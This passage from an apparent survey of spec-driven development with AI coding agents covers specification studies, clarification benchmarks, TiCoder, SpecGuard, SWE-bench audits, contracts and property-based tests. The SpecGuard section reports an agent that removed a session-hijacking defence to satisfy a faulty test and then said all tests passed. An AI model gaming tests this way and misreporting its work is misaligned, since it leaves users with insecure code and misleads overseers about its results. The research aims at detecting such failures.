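Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification. He concludes that developers should treat the specification as the lasting product and the code as something they can regenerate. He recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, and splitting any section that makes sense only alongside another. The specification should describe inputs, outputs and conditions, and a sentence that names a library or a data structure is probably too detailed. He also suggests giving the specification to two agents separately to see whether their programs behave alike.

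The experiment shows less about specifications of unfamiliar programs, because Claude has probably seen many descriptions of coding agents in training. Monperrus leaves open whether the technique works for much longer documents. He cites a specification of about 34,900 words from the company StrongDM as evidence that it may, though checking the result becomes harder.

*Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, January 2026) reports what can go wrong as a specification grows. Farchi is the IBM researcher who specified the online bank. The program specified in this study simulates how knowledge spreads among inventors in an organisation. At each stage, a group of inventors who all know one another may create a new item of knowledge. A facilitator can introduce people temporarily and earns a reward when an introduction leads to a new item.

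In the first attempt, the AI wrote the code immediately, and the researcher corrected it by running the simulation and checking the results. In the second, the AI first reviewed the specification. One problem it found was that the probability of creating an item, defined as the group's items divided by all items, is 0/0 at the start. The researcher set the probability to 1 in that case and clarified two other rules. The program then appeared correct on the first run, and the work took 20 minutes, about a sixth of the original time.

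That figure is weak evidence for the size of the saving, because the researcher was building the same thing a second time and already knew what had gone wrong. The first attempt took about four hours, but it covered more of the simulation and produced a seven-page report. Twenty minutes is a twelfth of four hours, so the one-sixth figure presumably refers only to the part that the researcher built twice.

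The AI review also missed an ambiguity. The AI had asked whether a smaller group inside a larger one counts separately, and it called the revised specification unambiguous even though the answers hadn't settled this. In the sample network of five people, the random choice is between two groups if only the largest count, but between eight if pairs count as well.

When the specification grew beyond a few pages, the AI occasionally left parts of it out of the program. For example, the specification called for the program to show which of the facilitator's strategies worked better, but the researcher had to repeat the request before the program did so. Abu Nassar and Farchi recommend dividing long specifications into modules, but they don't report how often the omissions happened. Short files don't remove the problem if the agent has to follow many of them. In a set of 257 public projects, Agarwal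 and colleagues found that the median specification had 673 words and the median project had 19 specifications.

Shortening a specification can also lose or change requirements. In another experiment, the researchers reduced the full specification to three paragraphs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 expand it back into formal notation. The model wrote that its version eliminated ambiguity, but that version omitted the limit on the number of introductions and had the simulation choose the group before the facilitator introduced anyone. Taken literally, this order means the facilitator can never earn a reward, because everyone in the chosen group already knows everyone else. The invariant that items created with and without the facilitator's help add up to the total would still hold.

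Abu Nassar and Farchi conclude that a specification must separate what the agent may decide from what it may not. In their example, the agent could design the user interface freely but was not supposed to change the order of events.

### Controlled studies

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested whether the content of a specification makes a difference in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They recruited 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a small Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could meet a set of requests. Everyone with the same task had the same deliberately incomplete description.

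One group of 24 started without writing a specification. The second group filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also covered invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between valid results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program and compared the results with what the participants had expected.

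| Specification | Mean number of failed tests | Expected minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +23 percentage points |
| Light template | 19.7 | +6 |
| Full template | 11.4 | −22 |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. Only one participant, who used the full template, passed every test. The full template also turned overconfidence into underconfidence, which is probably the safer mistake when deciding whether to release a program.

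The difference between the groups is large, but in one of the team's statistical models, which also estimates that the full template roughly halved failures, the effect is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also favoured the full template. The researchers based some of them on rules that they considered plausible but had not stated, and sorted them into categories that the template asked participants to think about, such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that the improvement may have come from the extra thinking rather than the document.

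The experiment can't show which fields of the template mattered most. Invariants and prohibitions have exactly the same association with success, probably because the same people wrote both. Acceptance criteria are associated with worse results, but in the templates as printed, only the light one has a field for them, so this may just reflect the difference between the groups.

Other studies have tested the tools themselves. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, ran four versions of an agent workflow on 32 feature requests in five existing projects. They measured completion time and whether the project's tests still passed, but their main measure was a quality score from another AI model. That model may give high scores to code that only looks right, so its scores are weaker evidence of correct behaviour than hidden tests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes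 a comparison of software teams during two months without Spec Kit and two months with it, tracking delivery time, bugs, incidents and how soon developers rewrote new code. These measures are closer to what a company cares about, but if a better AI model were released halfway through, the improvement it caused would look like a benefit of Spec Kit.

Practitioners have the same difficulty. Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed felt that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven work typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

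### Objections and replies

In a waterfall project, the team finishes the requirements before the design and the design before the code, and may discover only at the end that it planned the wrong thing. Zaninotto (2025) argues in *Spec-Driven Development* that the method revives this approach and risks burying quick, flexible work under layers of documents. Supporters reply that the specification can change at any time. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* describes specifications as "living artifacts" that a team revises and reviews like code, and GitHub points out that the agent can regenerate the plan and the code after each change.

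The reply is reasonable for one feature at a time, and Microsoft advises against using the full process for every change. However, some practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed made a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. Regenerating the code also can't undo everything the old version did. If the photo app has shrunk every picture to 1,024 pixels and deleted the originals, changing the requirement to 2,048 pixels won't restore the lost detail.

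Another objection is that precision takes the same effort in any language. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, argues that people can't avoid the complexity of code by writing a specification document instead. This is true of a specification that fixes every step. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications in their sample of established projects contain implementation detail, and three-quarters of those name things like functions, files or library versions. In existing systems, a specification can become longer than the code.

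A specification can be shorter than the program because it leaves decisions open. "Return the same items in ascending order" fully describes the result of sorting a list, and dozens of different programs satisfy it. But the specification still has to state every decision the author wants to control. The rule for reported photos needs a sentence in the specification as well as some lines in the program, and the author has to think it through whatever language it is written in.

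The most practical difficulty is that an agent can read a requirement and not follow it. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested two now-old models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on small games with clearly written requirements. Given the same text each time, DeepSeek-V3 met all 19 requirements for Arkanoid in only three of five runs. For Snake, both models failed some of the same requirements every time, including ones about timed events. Practitioners who used newer agents also told Agarwal and colleagues that the agents departed from specifications. Sometimes the text never reaches the model, as when Onagh and Nayebi's participants mentioned only 60% of the items from their full templates in their prompts.

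The usual response is to turn the requirements into tests that the program must pass. Piskala describes tools that run scenarios written in near-ordinary English, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect that". Such tests constrain the agent if they are right, but nearly all the practitioners in the interviews relied on tests that agents had written. An agent that assumes the 10 MB limit applies after shrinking can write both the code and the test on that assumption, and the test will pass even if the assumption is wrong.

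## Finding omissions and ambiguities before the code is written

A wrong assumption about the 10 MB limit is easy to correct before anyone has written code or tests that depend on it. Noticing it is harder, because an ambiguous sentence rarely looks ambiguous to the person who wrote it. Most methods for finding such gaps early compare two readings of the same text to find a case where they give different results.

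Suppose a shop wants a program that goes through the day's refund requests and must "remove duplicate refunds". On one day there are four requests:

| Request | Customer | Amount | Keep one copy | Hold every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 20 | pay | hold |
| 2 | Ben | 35 | pay | pay |
| 3 | Ana | 20 | drop | hold |
| 4 | Chloe | 15 | pay | pay |
| Total paid | | | 70 | 50 |

A shop that only wants to avoid paying twice would keep one copy of Ana's request. A shop worried about fraud might hold both until somebody has looked at them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the same ambiguity with numbers: removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] can leave [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Both versions of the refund program pay the same people on a day without repeated requests, so a test needs a case like Ana's to tell them apart. Her case also raises a question for the shop: "Ana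 has asked for 20 twice. Should the program pay her once or not at all?"

### Questions from programs that disagree

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, automated the search for such cases. Their system starts from a short written requirement and works as follows:

1. A language model writes some test inputs. Simple rules then vary them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
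2. The model writes several candidate programs for the same requirement.
3. The system runs every candidate on every input. If all the outputs match, it treats the requirement as clear and returns one of the candidates.
4. If they differ, it groups the candidates by their outputs and shows the model one program from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
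5. The system adds the questions and answers to the requirement, and the model writes the final program.

Repeating an item in a list is exactly the change that would turn one request from Ana into two.

Mu and colleagues used GPT-4 to test a system that asks questions only when it judges a requirement ambiguous. It judged 140 of 427 small Python problems ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With answers from ten people, the share of problems solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. A tool that asks questions whether or not the requirement is unclear reached only 73.77%. However, the people answering could see the benchmark's tests and expected results, so they knew what the code was supposed to do. A shop manager requesting software would not have those tests and may never have thought about the case the question raises.

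Today's coding agents can ask questions while they work, but they are often poor at deciding when to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks. Of these, 42% were missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information at the start, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask.

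The drop exaggerates how poorly the agents asked questions, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass, and tasks had 3.8 gaps on average. If an agent has a 60% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds every gap in a task with four gaps only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Asking questions only before starting work would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

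Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, nevertheless put all the questions first, since a client may not be available throughout a long project. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could inspect the supplied files and question a simulated client for as long as it liked. It then had to build the software without further help. For two of the models, the team also measured what happened without questions and with complete requirements:

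| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. These agents had explicit instructions to clarify critical details, which probably explains part of the contrast with Trinh and colleagues' results, although the models were also newer. A team using a coding agent can easily try instructing it to ask questions.

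An agent can get an answer and still misunderstand it. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent about the requirements in a separate run, so that the agent could not take hints from the quiz while it was programming. The agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements wrong even when the client had fully explained them.

### Approving concrete examples

One way to catch a misunderstanding is to show the user what the program would do in a particular case. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, does this with tests. The user describes a function, and a language model writes candidate programs and tests for it. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then shows the user one test, such as "Ana asks for 20 twice and receives 20", and asks whether it is right. After each answer,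 TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with it and chooses another test. The user ends up with a list of approved tests and a ranked list of programs that pass them.

To save the user's time, TiCoder asks about the test that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) split the candidates into those that pass a test and those that fail it, and define the test's score as the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. Suppose six of ten refund programs keep one copy and four hold both. The test with Ana's two requests then scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test that nine candidates pass scores 1/9, or 0.11, and a test that all ten pass scores zero. Ana's test removes at least four candidates whichever way the user answers.

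The user can also answer "undefined", meaning the function need not handle this input. For a refund of −20, that answer amounts to a precondition that refunds must be positive. In one version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test can supply the correct result.

In a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, according to Lahiri, and they reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, in which the average accuracy of the generated code rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. But the answers came from the benchmark's reference solution, so they included none of the mistakes a person might make when reading a test. Both experiments used small, self-contained Python functions.

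Lahiri now treats TiCoder as one part of a wider research programme called intent formalization, the translation of informal wishes into specifications a computer can check. These specifications range from single examples to complete formal ones. Lahiri argues that only the user can confirm that a specification is right, so each question a tool puts to the user should yield as much information as possible.

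Examples are easy to judge, but each covers only one case. Approving "Ana receives 20" doesn't settle what should happen if the second request arrives a month later. Lahiri notes that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some tests are hard for a user to assess. Few shop managers could say, for example, what a database should return if the power fails after a write but before the reply.

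### Comparing independent implementations

The same comparison works for whole programs if somebody builds more than one version. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) used AI to write five versions of a drawing application in about 120 evening hours. All five followed one specification of roughly 23,000 lines. Hickey then carried out the same numbered steps in each version and looked for differences.

One difference appeared within the first hour of testing the colour panel. When a user drags the saturation slider to zero, the colour turns grey whatever its hue. The Python and Rust versions reset the hue to zero, which stands for red. The OCaml and Swift versions kept the old hue. A user who started with green and dragged the slider down and up again got red in the first two versions and green in the others. The specification didn't cover this, so Hickey added a rule that the program must keep the old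 hue.

Something similar happened with the sliders for printing inks, where the other inks make no visible difference once black reaches 100%. Three of the four desktop versions reset the other inks to zero at that point. The fourth kept their values, as Hickey wanted.

According to Hickey, most gaps of this kind appear as soon as there is a second implementation, but these two examples suggest building a third implementation. Of the six possible pairs among the four versions, two agree about the hue, so a developer with only two versions would have had a one-in-three chance of missing that gap. Three of the six pairs agree about the inks, so the chance of missing that gap would have been one in two. With three versions, the hue gap would always have shown up, and the ink gap would have shown up in three cases out of four.

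The idea comes from N-version programming, a method from the 1980s in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. A majority vote would have got the inks wrong. To find gaps in a specification, a person should instead look at each disagreement and settle it in the text, as Monperrus also recommends.

Hickey's versions were not fully independent, because one developer supervised them all and they shared part of their design. Established standards often have implementations written by separate teams. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes a test of two such programs for mobile networks, OAI and srsRAN. A language model searched six protocols for points that the text leaves open, such as a message naming a session that is no longer active, and designed tests for them. The two programs behaved differently in 60 groups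 of cases. Of the tests behind these cases, 37 ran exactly as the model had designed them.

### Reading the text as an opponent

A hostile reader can find gaps in a specification without a second program. *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), a post about testing on the blog F# for Fun and Profit, describes a programmer who obeys every instruction but defeats its purpose. In a later post, *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell*, the task is to write a function that turns "aaaabbbcca" into a list of letters with their counts. The programmer's function returns the list for that string whatever the input, which satisfies the only example given.

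Krentsel and colleagues recommend that reviewers search for programs of this kind before deployment. Liu and colleagues' auditor did something similar with finished code, but a reviewer can start with the text of the requirement. Suppose the shop has answered the question about Ana, and its requirement is now "If two requests are the same, pay one of them."

| A program that obeys | The harm | A rule that would forbid it |
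|---|---|---|
| Pays Ana once and ignores Ben and Chloe | Customers lose valid refunds | Pay every request that has no duplicate |
| Pays Ana 1 instead of 20 | The refund is too small | Pay exactly the amount requested |
| Pays Ana again each time somebody runs the program | The shop pays twice after all | Never pay for a request that an earlier run has settled |
| Treats all requests from one customer as the same | A second purchase gets no refund | Define which details must match |

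An AI model can produce a list like this in seconds, and the shop can then decide which rules are worth adding. The advice is based on long experience in security and safety engineering rather than on experiments with coding agents, so it is hard to say what share of the gaps a hostile reader would find. Krentsel and colleagues also warn that reviewers who work from the same documents tend to miss the same things. Giving the hostile reader something that whoever wrote the requirement didn't use, such as last year's customer complaints, would probably help.

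### SpecGuard and contradictory tests

Sometimes the task comes with tests, which already provide a second reading of the description. If the tests contradict the description, an agent can pass them only by disobeying the description. In one experiment, the description required a defence against attackers taking over a user's session, but a faulty test required the opposite. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

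In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to prove that such a contradiction exists before the coding agent starts. Their system uses three AI agents and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean. It can't see the tests, because it might copy their mistakes.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
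3. A third agent connects the two, so that the inputs from the tests go into the function and Lean can compare the results.
4. If a result differs from what a test demands, Lean checks a proof that any program matching the function must fail the test.

One task is to make the web framework Django print years with four digits. The Lean function turns year 1 into "0001", but the altered test passes only if the result is "001", so no program can both follow the description and pass the test.

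Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. Claude Fable 5 found the most contradictions (72.8%), while GPT-5.6 Sol proved the most (51.1%). They also compared SpecGuard with an AI judge, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both. The judge simply read each task and gave a verdict, decided by the majority of five opinions.

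| | Contradiction found | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| AI judge | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more contradictions than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually reports when a result is inconclusive, and most of its findings come with a proof that others can check. If a team treated every inconclusive result as a warning, it would catch about 92% of the contradictory tasks but also delay about 24% of the sound ones.

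False alarms could outnumber correct ones when contradictions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tasks contained contradictions, SpecGuard at these rates would flag about 29 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 57 of the other 950.

The proofs apply to the Lean versions, which may misrepresent the original task. An expert checked 60 of them and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one proof, the result did not depend on what the test required. SpecGuard found 9 of 22 real contradictions from GitHub and proved 8 of those. It wrongly judged one other case consistent and was inconclusive on the remaining 12.

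### The SWE-bench audits

Some of SWE-bench's original tests were faulty. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

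- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a function for modular roots, while the tests also required fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

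The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, about 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review classified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so more tasks may be broken. The faults included task descriptions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

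The audits suggest that some of SpecGuard's false alarms may have been real faults, because Biyani and Dvijotham counted the unaltered tasks as sound. They also show a limit of its proofs, because the most common faults in SWE-bench Verified were omissions, which are not contradictions. The description doesn't forbid a function called `get_annotation`, so a program can both obey the description and pass the tests. The right verdict is "inconclusive", which the task's author could treat as a prompt to add the missing name.

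SpecGuard doesn't always give that verdict. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't specify. On these tasks, 56.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs were inconclusive, but 32.0% produced a proof of contradiction, presumably because the model took the expected behaviour from the existing code or its general knowledge.

Three engineers had approved each of the faulty tasks in 2024, so careful reading had not been enough to catch the faults. OpenAI found them by examining tasks that a capable model kept failing, which is another way of using disagreement.

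### Shared assumptions and later wishes

All these comparisons can find a problem only when the things being compared disagree. Suppose the shop has decided to keep one copy of any duplicate refund request, and every candidate program treats two requests as duplicates if the customer and the amount match. If Ana bought two shirts at 20 each and returned both, every candidate will refuse her second refund. Mu and colleagues' system would classify the requirement as clear because the outputs match.

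This may happen often, since solutions from the same model tended to omit the same things in Haing, Vidra and Setty's experiment. Using different models or people should help, but Hickey cites a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson that suggested even independently written programs often fail in the same ways.

The candidates can also share an assumption about something nobody mentioned. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a rule to silently drop duplicate refund requests. If every candidate invented the same rule, the shop would never be asked about it.

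The way a tool asks a question can give the user a chance to correct the tool. If a tool asks whether to pay Ana once or not at all, a manager may reply, "Twice, if she returned two shirts." With TiCoder, the same manager would reject both the test in which Ana receives 20 and the test in which she receives nothing. That would leave no candidates, a strong sign that they all shared a mistake.

Other requirements, such as human approval for large refunds, may occur to people only when they see the program running. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, on average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The simulated clients in their benchmark are given every requirement at the start and never change them, so its scores don't measure how well agents cope when clients think of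 new requirements or change their minds.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend building prototypes to bring out such wishes. The shop could run an early version of the refund program on last month's requests, without paying anyone, and ask the manager to review the refunds it would have made.

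## Contracts, types and property-based tests

In such a trial run, the manager might notice that the program would have refunded 60 and then 50 on an order that cost 100. The specification then gets a new rule that the total refunded on an order must never exceed what the customer paid.

A rule in a requirements file or a prompt works only if the agent follows it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, ranks constraints by what can break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or follows injected instructions, while one checked by ordinary code fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest kind doesn't fail at all, because it limits what the model is able to do.

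Programmers can have a machine enforce the refund rule in several ways, none of which requires a proof for all inputs.

| Form of the rule | When the check runs | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime contract | During each call to the refund function | Calls that go through that function |
| Type | When the compiler translates the program, before anyone runs it | Every path through the code that the compiler checks |
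| Database constraint | At each write to the table | Every write, whichever program makes it |
| Property-based test | Before release, usually after each change to the code | The sequences that the test happens to generate |
| Production monitor | After the event, every few minutes or every night | Every real order in the records it reads |

### Runtime contracts

A runtime contract is a set of preconditions, postconditions or invariants that the program evaluates as it runs. In Python, the icontract library attaches them to a function with the words `@require` and `@ensure`, and *SpecPylot* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model write them. The contract for `refund(order, amount)` could be:

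- Require: amount > 0, and refunded + amount ≤ paid.
- Ensure: refunded has risen by exactly the amount, and paid has not changed.

If the shop has already refunded 60 of the 100 paid, a request for 50 fails because it would bring the total refunded to 110, and the function stops before it contacts the payment company. The limit has to be a precondition because the money may already have been sent by the time a postcondition fails. The clause that keeps `paid` unchanged is a frame condition. Without it, a program could satisfy the limit by raising the recorded payment to 110.

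The easiest way to bypass the contract is to avoid calling the function, as a script that handles returns in bulk might do by contacting the payment company directly. The contract can also fail when calls overlap. If two refunds of 60 arrive together, both calls may read that nothing has been refunded, and the customer gets 120. *VibeContract* (2026), a proposal for adding contracts to AI-written code, lists concurrent systems and the runtime overhead of the checks among the unsolved problems.

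Contracts can also be switched off. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) encodes them as ordinary `assert` statements in Python and Java. Python skips these statements in its optimised mode, and Java ignores them by default, so a contract that worked in testing may do nothing in production.

### Types and database constraints

A type specifies what kind of value a variable may hold. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes refinement types, which add a condition, as in a `PositiveInt` that must be greater than zero. The type of a refund could be "a whole number of cents, greater than zero and at most paid − refunded". The compiler would then reject any program that might pass a larger amount to `refund`, so developers would discover a missing check before running the program.

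Most widely used languages lack refinement types, and their guarantee covers only the values the program has in memory. If the program reads a refunded total of 0 and another program then refunds 60, a second refund of 60 still type-checks against the old total.

A database constraint suits shared figures better. In PostgreSQL, the orders table could include `CHECK (refunded >= 0 AND refunded <= paid)`. The database then rejects a bad row whether a person or an agent wrote the code that sent it. Klaiber-Noble (2026) makes this point about a similar constraint in *Let Agents Write Code. Make Them Prove It's Right*. The check works only if the order's row keeps a running total of refunds. If each refund has its own row and the constraint compares only that amount with the payment, three refunds of 40 all pass and add up to 120.

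The two simultaneous refunds can satisfy the constraint and still break the rule. If each request has the database add 60 to the running total, the database processes them in turn and rejects the second because the total would be 120. The shop then won't overpay, as long as it sends money only after the write succeeds. But if the program does the addition itself, one update can be lost, as in the key-value store. Both requests then write 60, which satisfies the constraint, though the customer has received 120.

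Sometimes a different data layout makes the bad state impossible to record. Suppose the order consists of three items costing 30, 30 and 40, and the database stores only whether each item has been refunded. None of the eight possible combinations represents a refund of more than 100, the order's total. However, the shop can no longer record a refund for half an item. A faulty program could also still pay twice for an item already marked as refunded, because the layout restricts what the database can record, not what the program pays out.

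### Property-based tests

Anthropic observes that a developer who doesn't think to test an edge case probably didn't consider it in the code either. A property-based test generates the cases, so the developer doesn't have to think of each one. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a generator, which draws random valid inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether the program behaves acceptably on each one. Libraries such as Hypothesis for Python run the test and simplify any input that makes it fail.

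For the refund rule, the generator produces random sequences of payments, refunds and cancellations. The oracle adds up the money that a stand-in for the payment company has sent. It should not use the program's own `refunded` column, which may be wrong, as it was after the two simultaneous refunds.

Suppose the function `cancel` returns the full payment and ignores earlier refunds. One generated sequence might be:

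| Operation | Total sent to the customer |
|---|---|
| Pay 83 | 0 |
| Refund 12 | 12 |
| Refund 90 (the program refuses) | 12 |
| Refund 5 | 17 |
| Refund 7 | 24 |
| Cancel | 107 |

The test fails because 107 is more than 83. The library then shrinks the failure. It removes operations and lowers numbers, runs the test again, and keeps each smaller version that still fails. Here it would end with "pay 1, refund 1, cancel", after which the customer has received 2. This shorter sequence makes the mistake in `cancel` much easier to find.

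A wrong program can pass if the generator rarely produces an input that exposes the fault. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, so a fault that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a run. The chance can be far lower with a careless generator. If it picks order numbers at random from a million, nearly every refund will be for an order that doesn't exist, so the program will correctly refuse it and the test will pass without testing the rule. Sequences that run one operation at a time also can't expose the two simultaneous refunds.

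The oracle can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order, so a function that drops items would pass. *The Specification Spectrum* uses almost the same test to illustrate the method, and a function that always returns an empty list would pass it. The refund test has the same weakness, since a program that refuses every refund never pays out too much. The test needs a second property, that every valid request succeeds and pays exactly the amount requested.

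*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) lists other properties that apply to many programs. Decoding an encoded value should return the original, and an optimised function should give the same results as a simple version of it. Repeating an action, as in a retry, should have the same effect as doing it once, like the bank's once-only rule for payments.

AI agents can write property-based tests that find real faults. Naziri and colleagues used an agent to test ten large programs, including PostgreSQL and the GCC compiler, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and rejected 3. The programs' detailed documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests, whereas an agent testing a new refund program has only what the shop has written down.

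### Production monitors

A production monitor checks the rule against what happened in live use. Each night, for example, it could compare the payment company's statement with the shop's orders and list any order whose refunds exceed the payment. Stripe's search for clearing accounts that have not returned to zero works in a similar way. The monitor would find the bulk script's overpayments and the two simultaneous refunds. It would find an item refunded twice only if the order's total refunds exceeded the payment. It finds overpayments too late to prevent the first loss, but the shop can then stop further refunds and correct the program.

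If the monitor reads the shop's own `refunded` column instead of the statement, it will miss any money missing from that column. It will also miss refunds issued as gift vouchers unless somebody includes them. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as finding no violations, so the monitor should report how many orders it checked.

### Restricted languages and a ledger schema

Another approach is to limit what the agent can write. A domain-specific language is a small language for one kind of work, such as SQL for database queries. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) argues that these languages suit agents because they offer few ways to express the same thing and usually come with a validator, a program that rejects ill-formed text. The agent writes a draft, runs the validator and uses the error message to fix the draft, without waiting for a person. The errors are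 easier to act on because they use the terms of the task. For example, an error in the article's language for testing distributed systems is "you cannot select an action before choosing a client".

Klaiber-Noble describes a commercial example, the ledger service FRAGMENT. The agent writes a schema that lists the accounts, the entry types and how each type moves money. FRAGMENT rejects any entry type whose debits and credits don't balance.

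Suppose the shop keeps a fee of 2 on returned goods, and the agent defines a refund that debits sales by the full amount and credits cash by that amount minus the fee. For a refund of 30, the debit is 30 but the credit is only 28, so the validator rejects the definition before any program can use it. The agent can fix the definition by crediting the missing 2 to fee income. FRAGMENT then generates a code library from the schema, and application code that uses the library can post only the entries the schema defines.

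But the accounting rules don't include the shop's rule. A refund of 110 on an order of 100 has a debit of 110 and a credit of 110, so it balances. To reject this refund, the schema would need to give each order an account that the payment fills and refunds draw down, and the language would need to support a lower bound of zero on that account's balance.

Klaiber-Noble, writing for the company that sells FRAGMENT, gives no measurements. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* also relies on experience. It acknowledges that designing and maintaining a language takes a lot of work, and that the benefit lasts only while the language stays small. For a single refund program, this approach probably makes sense only if a suitable language already exists.

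### Why tests should come from the specification

An agent that has just written `cancel` may read its own code to decide what a test should expect. The code refunds the full payment, so the agent writes "pay 100, refund 20, cancel, expect another 100", and the test passes. When somebody later corrects the final refund to 80, the test fails, as if the correction had broken something.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests enforce faults, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had AI write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.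 Existing tools would do worse, because they discard tests that fail on the current code, including any that reveal a fault. Several changes later, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their faults. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real mistakes may differ.

A specification provides expected results that don't depend on the code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had AI write small Python functions from short descriptions, then had another model write tests and used the failures to repair the code. One version of the tester saw only the description and a reminder to cover edge cases. The other also saw a list of rules and wrote one test for each. Hidden tests judged the final code on eight tasks:

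| Tester | Faulty drafts caught | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Description and reminder | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Description and rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

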